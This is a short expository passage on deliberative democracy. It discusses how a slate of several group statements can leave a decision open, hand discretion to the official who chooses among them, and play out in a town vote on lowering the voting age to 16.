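The drawback of a slate is that it can leave the question undecided. This matters little when the statements are compatible. A company could adopt all five rules about chatbots, since a chatbot can protect privacy and still be truthful. But a legislature could not enact both the three pro-choice positions and the pro-life one in the abortion slate. Legislators would learn roughly how opinion divides and what each side wants, but they would still have to choose.

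A slate gives some power to whoever makes that choice. An official who receives one group statement has to accept it or explain why not, but if she receives five, she can pick the one closest to what she already intended and truthfully claim that the public asked for it. Reporting how many people each statement represents would make this harder, which is another reason to insist on balance.

If the town published its slate and then held a vote, the 60 residents who want a voting age of 16 would outvote the other 40. The 25 who worry about schools would lose, but their condition would be on record, and the council could still meet it by improving the teaching. The 15 who care about legal adulthood would also lose, and with a slate of five statements the council might never have learned why they objected.
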